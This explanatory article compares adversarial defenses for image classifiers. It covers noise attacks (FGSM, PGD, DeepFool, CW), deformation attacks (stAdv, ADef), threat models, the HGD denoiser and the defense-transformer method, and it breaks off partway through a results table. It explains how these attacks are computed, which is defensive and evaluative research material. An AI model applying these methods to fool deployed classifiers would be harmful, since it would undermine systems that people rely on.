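# Fair Comparison of Adversarial Defenses: Training on Linear Attacks and Testing on Mixed Attack Types

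## Noise attacks, deformation attacks and what a robustness score measures

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label such as "truck" or "airplane". These classifiers are now nearly always neural networks. A defense is any method that makes a classifier harder to fool, whether by training it differently or by cleaning the picture first. Researchers score a defense by attacking the defended classifier and counting how many test pictures still get the right label. The score depends on the defense, but also on which attacks went into building it, which attacks the researchers ran in the test, and how much the attacker knew.

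These choices matter most when the test includes a kind of attack that was absent from training. In *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained defenses on "linear" attacks, which add noise to the pixels, and tested them on both linear attacks and "non-linear" attacks, which bend the image.

### Pictures, budgets and scores

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes CIFAR-10, a standard collection for this research, as 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation pictures. Researchers usually crop these to squares, and a square of 224 pixels a side is 150,528 numbers.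 On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ordinary image file stores values in steps of 1/255, which is why papers in this field use fractions with 255 as the denominator.

The network turns the numbers into one score per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Its loss measures how wrong it is, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, whereas an attacker raises the loss by adjusting the picture without changing the network.

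The change has to be small, or the attacker could paste in another photograph. The limit on its size is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common ways to measure that size: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2), and the largest change to any single number (the maximum norm, or L∞). The usual maximum-norm budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and *VanillaBench* (2026) collects published defenses for these settings. Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another in any simple way. On CIFAR-10, a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image by up to eight steps each. Changing every number by the full eight steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the common L2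 budget of 0.5.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Ideally, it would count only the pictures for which no change within the budget flips the label. A real attack finds only some of the changes that work, so the measured score is an upper bound on the ideal one, and a weak attack can make it much too high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a maximum-norm budget of 0.7. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. No classifier could then do better than guess, so the 70% score reflected the weakness of the attack.

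Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions, had a similar history. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every picture they tried.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest noise attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from a straight-line approximation of the loss. Let x be the picture, δ the change, and g the gradient, a list that gives for each of the n input numbers how fast the loss L rises as that number rises. For a small change,

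L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under a maximum-norm budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximize the sum one term at a time: +ε where the gradient is positive, −ε where it is negative. In one line,

δ = ε · sign(g)

and each term then contributes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ. If m is the average of those absolute values, the predicted rise in the loss is ε · n · m.

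A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. If m is 0.01, each value has little effect on the loss by itself, but with ε = 8/255 the predicted rise in loss is 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, this rise would multiply that probability by about 0.38, lowering it from 90% to 34%. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If every gradient entry had size 0.01 and the noise had random signs, most of the terms would cancel and the loss would typically change by about 0.017. In the attack, thousands of small changes all raise the loss, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single change exceeds ε.

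Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a best change proportional to g itself, so the numbers with the steepest gradients change the most.

For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, FGSM finds the most harmful change within the budget. When Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked such a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, which is not linear, FGSM only approximates the most harmful change. Goodfellow's group took its success on deep networks as evidence that these behave almost linearly near a picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that explanation. A network built from the usual piecewise-linear units divides the space of pictures into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The original picture and its FGSM version lay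 in different regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools networks, but it uses only the gradient at the original picture, and the gradient changes as the picture does, so better attacks are possible.

### Noise attacks with more steps

I-FGSM, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), improves on FGSM by recomputing the gradient at every step. Each step changes every pixel value by 1/255, then clips the picture to within ε of the original. For ε = 8/255, the paper's rule gives ten steps.

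Mądry and his co-authors made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard version. It starts from a random point inside the budget, and a suffix gives the number of steps, as in PGD-100. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls I-FGSM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start and advises against counting them as two different tests. The case for using PGD as a yardstick rests on an experiment in which the attack kept reaching almost the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. One CIFAR-10 network that they trained to resist PGD had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean pictures and, with an attack budget of 8/255, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

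*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, with no fixed limit on its size. If a classifier were linear, the boundary between two labels would be a flat plane, and the shortest path across it would be perpendicular. DeepFool approximates the boundaries around the current picture by such planes, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes, with a final 2% overshoot to clear the boundary. On CIFAR-10, its changes were four to five times smaller than those FGSM needed to fool the same networks on 90% of pictures. Such an attack naturally produces a distance, so a researcher who wants to report an accuracy instead must decide how large a change still counts.

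The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a numerical optimizer to minimize the squared size of the change plus a constant times a second term, which compares the logit of the wrong class with the highest of the others. A search over the constant finds the smallest change that fools the network. A confidence setting makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin, which helps the picture fool other networks too. Mądry's group also used the name CW for a version of PGD that uses the same logit comparison with a fixed limit on the size of the change.

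The effect of extra attack steps varies between models, which makes comparing them harder. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the same L2 budget of 0.25 throughout. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% correctly after a ten-step attack, but only 8.4% after a 200-step attack. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points, and their ten-step scores essentially didn't help predict which ones would (rank correlation −0.006).

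Their explanation goes back to the straight line. They measure everything in units of the drop that the linear approximation predicts in the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. In those units λ is the lead on the clean picture, κ is how far the real one-step attack falls short of the prediction, and ρ is how much further the many-step attack gets than the single step. The picture survives when

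λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0

On a linear network, κ and ρ would both be zero, and a lead of more than 1 would be conclusive. On real networks ρ can be large, and it is the only one of the three that changes with the number of steps. The median ρ after ten steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later collapse, so a short attack can help predict a collapse that its accuracy score doesn't show.

### Attacks that move pixels

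A deformation attack gives each pixel of the new picture a horizontal and a vertical displacement, which determine where in the original the pixel gets its colour. That location usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, which is called bilinear interpolation. The complete set of displacements is called a displacement field.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built stAdv this way in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. An optimizer adjusts the whole displacement field at once to minimize the sum of a misclassification term, borrowed from CW, and a roughness penalty, which adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. The penalty keeps the deformation smooth but doesn't limit the size of the displacements, so shifting the entire picture sideways would incur no penalty. On two undefended CIFAR-10 networks,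 the attack produced the targeted wrong label in about 99% of cases.

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts DeepFool's procedure to moving pixels. It uses a linear function to approximate how a small displacement field affects the class scores, solves for a small field that should be enough to change the label, smooths that field and applies it, then repeats the process on the deformed image. About four rounds were enough on ImageNet. *ADef* measures a deformation by the largest distance any pixel moves, and counts an attack as successful only if that distance is no more than three pixels. The attack succeeded on 98.94% of the images that one ImageNet network had classified correctly, and on 99.78% for another network.

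A small displacement can change pixel values by far more than a typical noise budget allows. If a black area (value 0) meets a white area (value 1) along a vertical line, sliding the picture sideways by half a pixel changes a pixel at the line by 0.5, because its new value comes half from black and half from white. That is about 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. On ImageNet photographs, Alaifari and colleagues report deformations whose longest displacement averaged about 0.6 pixel on both networks. These deformations changed the most affected pixel value by about 0.2, or 12 to 13 times the 4/255 budget.

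Noise can produce pictures that deformation cannot. In a patch of even blue sky, neighbouring pixels all have the same colour, so averaging them gives that colour again. A small displacement therefore leaves the inside of the patch unchanged, whereas FGSM can add noise to all of it. Neither attack can produce all the pictures the other can, so a guarantee for every change within 8/255 would still not cover the half-pixel shift. Learning to remove faint noise also doesn't train a defense to handle displaced edges.

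### Two meanings of "linear"

Li and colleagues call an adversarial example "linear" if it is the clean picture plus a small perturbation, and they include FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW in this category. Their "non-linear" category covers stAdv and ADef, which deform the picture. In the derivation of FGSM, "linear" describes how the attacker finds the perturbation, by replacing the loss with a straight line, rather than the resulting picture. Most of the attacks fit one meaning but not the other.

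| Attack | What it changes | How it finds the change | What limits the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Pixel values | One linear approximation of the loss | Fixed budget |
| I-FGSM, PGD | Pixel values | A new gradient at every step | Fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Pixel values | A new linear approximation of the class scores at every step | Seeks the smallest L2 change |
| CW | Pixel values | Numerical optimization of size and logits | Seeks the smallest change |
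| stAdv | Pixel positions | Numerical optimization of the displacement field | Penalty on roughness |
| ADef | Pixel positions | A new linear approximation at every step | Longest displacement |

PGD and CW are called linear only because they add noise to the image. Both follow the curved loss surface as far as their steps allow, so "linear" does not mean weak or simple here. ADef is classed as "non-linear" even though it works entirely by repeated linear approximation. Added noise does not define the groups either, because subtracting the original image from a deformed one gives a difference that can also be called noise. The groups differ in the set of changes the attack searches and in how the size of those changes is measured.

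### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and knowledge causes the most problems. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Capabilities are the kind of change the attacker can make and its budget.

An oblivious attacker computes the attack against the undefended classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary" and also describes a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of defense and how it was trained but does not have the trained defense itself. A white-box attacker has all the parameters of both the classifier and the defense. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense under test, so white-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. A researcher who has every parameter can still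 run PGD with its default settings, which may fail only because the defense makes the gradients useless (gradient masking). An adaptive attacker would look for the reason and switch to another loss function, or use only the classifier's outputs.

Papers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" with slightly different meanings, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out. One example is HGD, a network that cleans an image before it reaches a fixed classifier. Its developers tested it against what they called "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker had full access to the classifier but took no account of the cleaner. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) notes that the HGD paper itself acknowledged that "oblivious" was the right term under Carlini and Wagner's definition.

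A defense's accuracy can differ greatly depending on which network is used to compute the attack. Mądry's team tested the same defended CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD in two ways. It kept 50.0% accuracy when they computed the attack on the network itself, and 86.0% when they computed it on a copy with ordinary training.

Athalye and Carlini conclude that security against oblivious attacks is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum. That seems right about security, but oblivious tests have one advantage for comparing defenses, because every defense receives exactly the same attacked pictures. Adaptive tests use different pictures for each defense, made specifically to defeat it, so the comparison depends on whether the attackers tried equally hard each time.

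Carlini's group say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the threat model stated for that defense. If a defense is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack using another kind of change is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim. In their checklist, they also tell anyone who proposes a general defense to try broader changes, including rotations and translations. Deformation attacks are therefore a fair test of a defense that is claimed to handle unknown attacks, but for one that is claimed only to remove noise, they measure how well it works beyond its intended use.

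### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Two published scores may differ because of the training attacks, the test attacks, the budget, the network architecture, the attacker's knowledge, or the method of combining several results into one number. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that threat models are hard to compare because there is no formal account of attacker knowledge.

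A defense can overfit to the attacks used in training. Carlini and his co-authors warn that testing it with the same attacks is therefore likely to overestimate its robustness, even if those attacks are considered the strongest available.

The same attack can perform differently in different software libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attack implementations by how close each came to the best known result across the full range of budgets. APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

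*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) calls keeping the budget fixed "essential for fair comparison". *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead proposes comparing accuracy over a range of budgets, so that the result doesn't depend on picking a value that suits one method. Both approaches work within one norm, but neither establishes how many 255ths of noise equal half a pixel of displacement, so a test that mixes noise with deformation has no common budget to hold fixed.

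Network architecture affects robustness but is easy to overlook. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Xiao and colleagues attacked have 0.47 million and 46.16 million parameters, and in Mądry's experiments larger networks withstood attacks better after the same training. The accuracy a defense loses on clean pictures relative to an ordinary model also matters, but *VanillaBench* finds that papers rarely report it.

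Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean pictures correctly. A noise attack fools it on pictures 1 to 40, and a deformation attack fools it on pictures 41 to 80. Robust accuracy is 60% under each attack, and so is the average. But an attacker who can choose between the two for each picture can fool the classifier on 80 pictures, so worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures that survive every attack, is 20%. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 73% and leave the worst case at 20%. The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the test includes. If there are six noise attacks and two deformation attacks, noise gets three quarters of the weight. Carlini and his co-authors recommend taking the worst attack for each picture before averaging over the pictures, which gives 20% in this example.

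## A denoiser trained on gradient-sign attacks on ImageNet

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a cleaning network, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), on ImageNet pictures attacked with FGSM and I-FGSM, and tested it with the same two attacks. It beat the strongest defense then available for large pictures, and an entry built on it won a public competition that year. It is no longer an effective defense, since Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% with an attack that took the denoiser into account. Researchers still include it in comparisons, and its original tests are an early example of training and testing on attacks from the same family.

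### Why cleaning the pixels was not enough

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to give it attacked pictures and reward it for returning the clean ones. Liao's group tried this first, with a pretrained classifier called Inception v3 whose weights they left alone. If x is the clean picture and x̂ is the denoiser's output, the loss was

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences over all the pixel values. (The paper calls this a pixel guided denoiser and shortens it to "PGD", which has nothing to do with the attack of that name.)

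They tried two designs for the denoiser. An autoencoder squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. This lost so much detail that accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. A U-Net adds shortcuts that carry fine detail around the narrow layer. Their U-Net estimated only the noise, which they subtracted from the picture, and kept clean accuracy at 75.3%.

The U-Net removed noise but did not improve the classifier's accuracy. At ε = 16 (in steps of 1/255), attacks computed on the classifier changed pixel values by an average of 0.0437, and the U-Net reduced this error to 0.0164. The classifier got 13.8% of the denoised images right, slightly fewer than the 14.4% it got right with no defense. Unattacked images passed through the same U-Net had an average error of 0.0150, and the classifier still labelled 75.3% of them correctly. The loss was therefore almost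 the same for two sets of images with accuracies of 75% and 14%.

To find out what was going wrong, Liao and his co-authors followed the leftover noise through the classifier. Write fₗ(x) for the numbers that layer l produces from picture x. The relative disturbance at that layer, for a changed picture x′, is

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

Averaged over 30 attacked images, the disturbance left after cleaning grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to that of an uncleaned attacked image and far above that of random noise. The paper calls this error amplification. This fits the way FGSM works, because whatever part of the attack survives cleaning still pushes the loss in one direction, whereas ordinary reconstruction errors mostly cancel.

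Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, saw a similar pattern in another network. Attacked pictures produced strong activity in the middle layers at places with no relevant content. They warn that this noise is easy to see but hard to measure across models.

### Matching the classifier's outputs

HGD keeps the U-Net and moves the loss from the pixels to a high layer of the classifier:

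L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

Each training step runs the clean image through the frozen classifier and records the output of layer l. The denoiser then cleans the attacked version, which goes through the same classifier, and the step compares the two outputs of layer l. Only the denoiser's weights change. In the "feature" version, l is the last convolutional layer, and in the "logits" version it is the layer that outputs the class scores. Neither version needs the correct labels. A third version does, because it uses the ordinary classification loss. The logits version became the default.

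HGD's output contains more pixel noise than the attacked picture. When Liao's team plotted each denoiser's correction against the true adversarial noise, the slope was below 1 for the pixel denoiser, which removed too little, and above 1 for HGD. They concluded that HGD's correction partly removes the attack and partly adds other changes that help the classifier.

The pixel denoiser failed partly because it undercorrected. When Liao and colleagues doubled its correction in their supplement, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16, but HGD was still much more accurate.

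### What went into training and what came up in the test

The training set started from 30,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 30 from each class. Each picture went through seven attack recipes:

- FGSM computed on Inception v3, on Inception-ResNet v2 and on ResNet-50 v2 separately (three recipes)
- FGSM computed on the three networks combined
- I-FGSM with two, four and eight steps, computed on the three combined (three recipes)

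That makes 210,000 adversarial pictures. The budget for each was a random whole number from 1 to 16.

The researchers tested the denoiser on 10,000 other pictures, attacked at ε = 4 and ε = 16. For the first test set, they used FGSM computed on Inception v3, the defended network, and four-step I-FGSM computed on the three training networks combined. The training set includes both attacks computed on the same networks, so only the pictures were new. The second test set used the same two attacks computed on Inception v4, which was not used in training.

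The main competing defense was ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on adversarial images, some of them computed on other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two attacks.

| Defense | Clean | Defended network, ε = 4 | Defended network, ε = 16 | Held-out network, ε = 4 | Held-out network, ε = 16 |
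|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD, feature version | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| HGD, logits version | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| HGD, class-label version | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

HGD loses almost no accuracy on clean images and scores higher than the rival defense in every comparison, but the averages hide that its lead is much larger under FGSM than under I-FGSM. On the first test set at ε = 16, the logits version of HGD scored 74.2% against the rival's 58.3% under FGSM, but only 64.1% against 57.7% under I-FGSM. An extra experiment used attacks computed on five networks at once. At ε = 16, HGD scored 70.5% against 50.2% under FGSM, but the two defenses were practically tied under eight-step I-FGSM,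 at 59.4% and 59.3%. The supplement describes HGD as ahead "by a large margin" in this experiment, which is true only for FGSM.

FGSM was also a poor attack at the larger budget, evidently because its single long step overshot. The undefended classifier kept 21.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4 and 23.9% at ε = 16, although an attacker with a budget of 16 could still use a change of 4.

The class-label version also has an odd score, doing better on pictures attacked at ε = 4 (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%). Attacks should not make pictures easier to classify, so the denoiser had probably learned to exploit traces these particular attacks leave. Liao's paper mentions a known effect of this sort, label leaking, in which an FGSM picture computed from the true label carries information about that label.

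### How fair the comparison was

The two defenses were trained on different attacks. Tramèr's group used a one-step relative of FGSM that pushes the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. HGD was trained on FGSM itself and on I-FGSM with three different step counts, so only HGD had trained on iterative attacks like the four-step one in the test. This difference can't fully explain HGD's lead, which was largest under FGSM, an attack close to the one Tramèr's group used in training. Still, the experiment changed both the method and the training attacks, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Training HGD on one-step attacks alone would have helped to separate the two effects.

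Liao and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. Adversarial training must compute new attacks as the classifier changes, and they considered anything slower than FGSM impractical on ImageNet. HGD's classifier never changes, so its attacks can be computed once and stored, which makes a wider choice of training attacks a real advantage of the method. The obstacle to using slower attacks in adversarial training was computing time. Two years later, Xie's team trained an ImageNet classifier on 30-step PGD, which took 128 GPUs about 38 hours.

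HGD also used less training data. It was trained with 30,000 clean pictures and fewer than 30 passes through its training set, while the rival defense used all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and about 200 passes. This comparison somewhat favors HGD, because HGD sits in front of a classifier already trained on ImageNet, while the rival has to learn to classify and to resist attacks at once. The figures are still a fair measure of the training needed to add protection to an existing classifier.

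The paper also tested whether HGD transfers to other networks and classes. A ResNet behind a denoiser trained with Inception v3 reached 75.8% and 71.7% accuracy at the two budgets on the first test set, compared with 76.1% and 72.9% behind a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. Another denoiser was trained on only 750 of the 1,000 classes, and accuracy on attacked pictures from the other 250 was 73.9% and 65.7% (the classifier was trained on all 1,000). These are good results, but the attacks were always FGSM and I-FGSM, even when the pictures, classes and networks changed.

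Liao's group concluded that HGD's ability to denoise depends on what its training set represents, and proposed adding other kinds of attack, such as those a neural network generates. Li and colleagues later tested a CIFAR-10 version on deformation attacks, and its accuracy was 82.57% under ADef but 44.71% under stAdv.

### A footnote about "white-box"

The HGD paper acknowledges in a footnote that the "white-box" attacks in these tests were oblivious attacks. Its abstract, however, says without qualification that HGD makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats that claim.

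Liao and his co-authors argue that black-box attacks matter more in practice, because attackers rarely have a system's weights. This threat model is defensible, but a black-box attacker may still know that a defense is in use.

HGD was also trained on fixed images attacked through the classifier alone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, point out that such denoisers never train on attacks aimed at the denoiser itself. Using stored attacks meant that HGD took less compute to train, but left it unprepared for these attacks. When they retrained HGD on CIFAR-10 with attacks computed through the denoiser and classifier together, it withstood adaptive attacks better but was still partly vulnerable. Papers on newer cleaning methods, such as *NADD* (2026), measure robust accuracy with adaptive attacks.

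### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference in which independent teams wrote the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses. Attack programs received 5,000 secret images in batches of 100 and had to fool classifiers they could not query. Each batch had a maximum-norm budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks that ran properly.

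The HGD entry won with a score of 0.9532, against 0.9235 for second place. It was trained on what the paper calls 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16, applied to 15,000 pictures, though two of the 14 were just clean pictures and pictures with random noise. Most of the others were versions of I-FGSM computed on seven or eight networks at once. The entry averaged four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of the four classifiers had been trained with ensemble adversarial training, so the win is weak evidence about whether that method or denoising is better.

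The score of 0.95 also can't be compared with the 75% from the paper's own tests. The organisers had picked easy images, and Tramèr's network classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly in the first development round. Many of the attacks were also weak. The organisers note that targeted attacks, which made up 65 of the 156 submissions, did much worse than untargeted ones.

Kurakin's report also gives each defense's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. For the HGD entry this was 11.8%, lower than for any of the next three finishers. The best defense by this measure had 53.6% accuracy but ranked 24th by average score, with 0.872. It randomly altered images before passing them to Tramèr's network.

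That network came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with a score of 95.3%. Its makers then published it, so anyone could compute attacks on it directly, and in the final round it scored 77.3% and came 56th. Publication may not account for all of the drop, because the attacks had generally improved by then and the images were new.

Xie and colleagues later scored the winning HGD entry more strictly, by its worst-case accuracy under five of the best attacks from the 2017 contest. It scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks that lowered its accuracy most. The attack budget of 32/255, twice the largest that HGD had trained on, explains part of this result. But a network that Xie's team had trained on PGD, also with a budget of 16/255, scored 43.1% under the same five attacks. The 2018 contest adopted the stricter rule, and only two teams scored above 10%.

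Attacks made without access to the defense have improved since. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 90.3% against six defenses, including HGD, using only images computed on other networks. HGD is still used to test such attacks, and is one of five defenses in the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026).

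## Training on linear attacks and testing on both kinds: the protocol of Li and colleagues

Liao's group compared HGD with ensemble adversarial training, but the two defenses were trained on different attacks, so it was unclear whether the results reflected the methods or the training attacks. Li and colleagues instead trained HGD and a new defense of their own on the same noise attacks. They then tested both defenses on noise and on deformations, which neither had been trained on. On CIFAR-10, HGD kept about 90% accuracy under noise but only 44.71% under stAdv, a deformation attack, while the new defense kept 85.59% under stAdv. On ImageNet, the two defenses' accuracies were within two points of each other.

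*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* also starts from the observation that models trained on some types of attack generally do badly on unseen types. It tries to learn features that stay the same whatever the attack, while Li's group tried a geometric approach.

### Moving the picture back

Li and colleagues argue that attacked pictures tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, so a small, well-chosen change could move them back across it. They use an affine transformation, which can rotate, scale and shift a picture. Their "defense transformer" chooses one for each picture and passes the transformed picture to an ordinary classifier, whose weights stay frozen.

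"Transformer" here does not mean the architecture behind language models. The word comes from Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, who wanted a network to straighten and centre an object before classifying it. Their module works in three steps. A small network looks at the picture and outputs six numbers. A second step uses these to work out, for the pixel at position (x, y) in the new picture, the position (x′, y′) in the old picture where it gets its colour:

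x′ = θ₁₁x + θ₁₂y + θ₁₃

y′ = θ₂₁x + θ₂₂y + θ₂₃

The third step is to read off the colours by bilinear interpolation, as in deformation attacks. The six numbers form a matrix with rows [θ₁₁ θ₁₂ θ₁₃] and [θ₂₁ θ₂₂ θ₂₃].

Positions run from −1 to 1 across the picture. The rows [1 0 0] and [0 1 0] leave the picture unchanged. Changing θ₁₃ from 0 to 0.0625 shifts a CIFAR-10 picture sideways by one pixel, because 32 pixels cover a width of 2. A five-degree rotation sets θ₁₁ and θ₂₂ to 0.996 and the other two rotation entries to −0.087 and 0.087. This moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 1.4 pixels. The full matrix also allows skew.

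All three steps have usable gradients, so the classifier's error can train the network that outputs the six numbers. Nobody has to supply the correct rotation for each picture. If T is the defense with weights w, f the frozen classifier, x̃ an attacked training picture and y its correct label, training looks for the weights that minimize the average of

ℓ( f( T(x̃; w) ), y )

where ℓ is the usual classification loss. Li's group also tried adding a regularizer, but on one CIFAR-10 network accuracy fell from 88.91% without it to 80.39% at its full weight, so they left it out. This is close to the loss that Liao and colleagues used for the class-label version of HGD.

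Li and colleagues found that the original spatial transformer, a shallow network, was not good at predicting corrections, so they put a U-Net, the type of network HGD uses, in front of it. The U-Net raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 78.81% to 90.41%, and accuracy under FGSM from 57.18% to 92.34%. An autoencoder in its place did much worse, with 70.06% on clean pictures and 63.82% under FGSM. Without a U-Net, the spatial transformer scored 73.76% under stAdv, well above HGD, but only 52.89% under ADef, well below HGD. The geometric correction therefore accounts for some of the method's success, but much also depends on the U-Net.

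An affine transformation can help against an attack because attacks depend on the exact position of each pixel. Interpolation also averages neighbouring pixels, so where one has gone up by 8/255 and the next down by 8/255, the two changes average to zero. The transformation cannot subtract noise, because the noise moves with the picture. It also cannot reverse stAdv exactly, since stAdv's displacement field for a CIFAR-10 picture has 2,048 numbers and an affine transformation has six.

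Li's results for random affine transformations support the idea that attacks are fragile in this way. PGD-100 lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 93.51% to zero. When a random transformation was applied to each picture first, accuracy under PGD-100 was 22.11%. The transformations also lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 36.98%, because most of them were harmful in themselves, so the defense has to learn which transformation to apply.

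The revised version, *Learning defense transformations for counterattacking adversarial examples* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* with a slightly different title and list of authors. The 2021 abstract says the team verified "theoretically and empirically" that suitable corrections exist, but the 2023 abstract claims only empirical verification.

### A training set without deformations

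HGD estimates the noise in a picture and subtracts it. Li and colleagues reasoned that stAdv and ADef add no noise, so pictures attacked with them would not suit HGD's training. To keep the comparison fair, they also left these pictures out of their own method's training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), they trained on FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW attacks. On ImageNet, they trained on FGSM alone.

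The CIFAR tests used the same noise attacks on new pictures, and then the two deformation attacks. All of these attacks were oblivious. The classifier was ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers, and there were five rivals besides HGD:

- random affine transformation
- a cropping ensemble, which combines predictions from several crops of the picture
- mixup inference, which blends the picture with others before classifying it
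- feature denoising, the method of Xie's team, which puts noise filters inside the classifier
- BaRT, which applies a barrage of random image alterations

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the two deformation attacks first.

| Defense | Clean | stAdv | ADef | DeepFool | CW | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.51 | 0.39 | 4.25 | 5.08 | 3.66 | 21.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
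| Random transformation | 36.98 | 32.88 | 33.73 | 37.10 | 31.06 | 25.21 | 18.08 | 23.39 | 22.11 |
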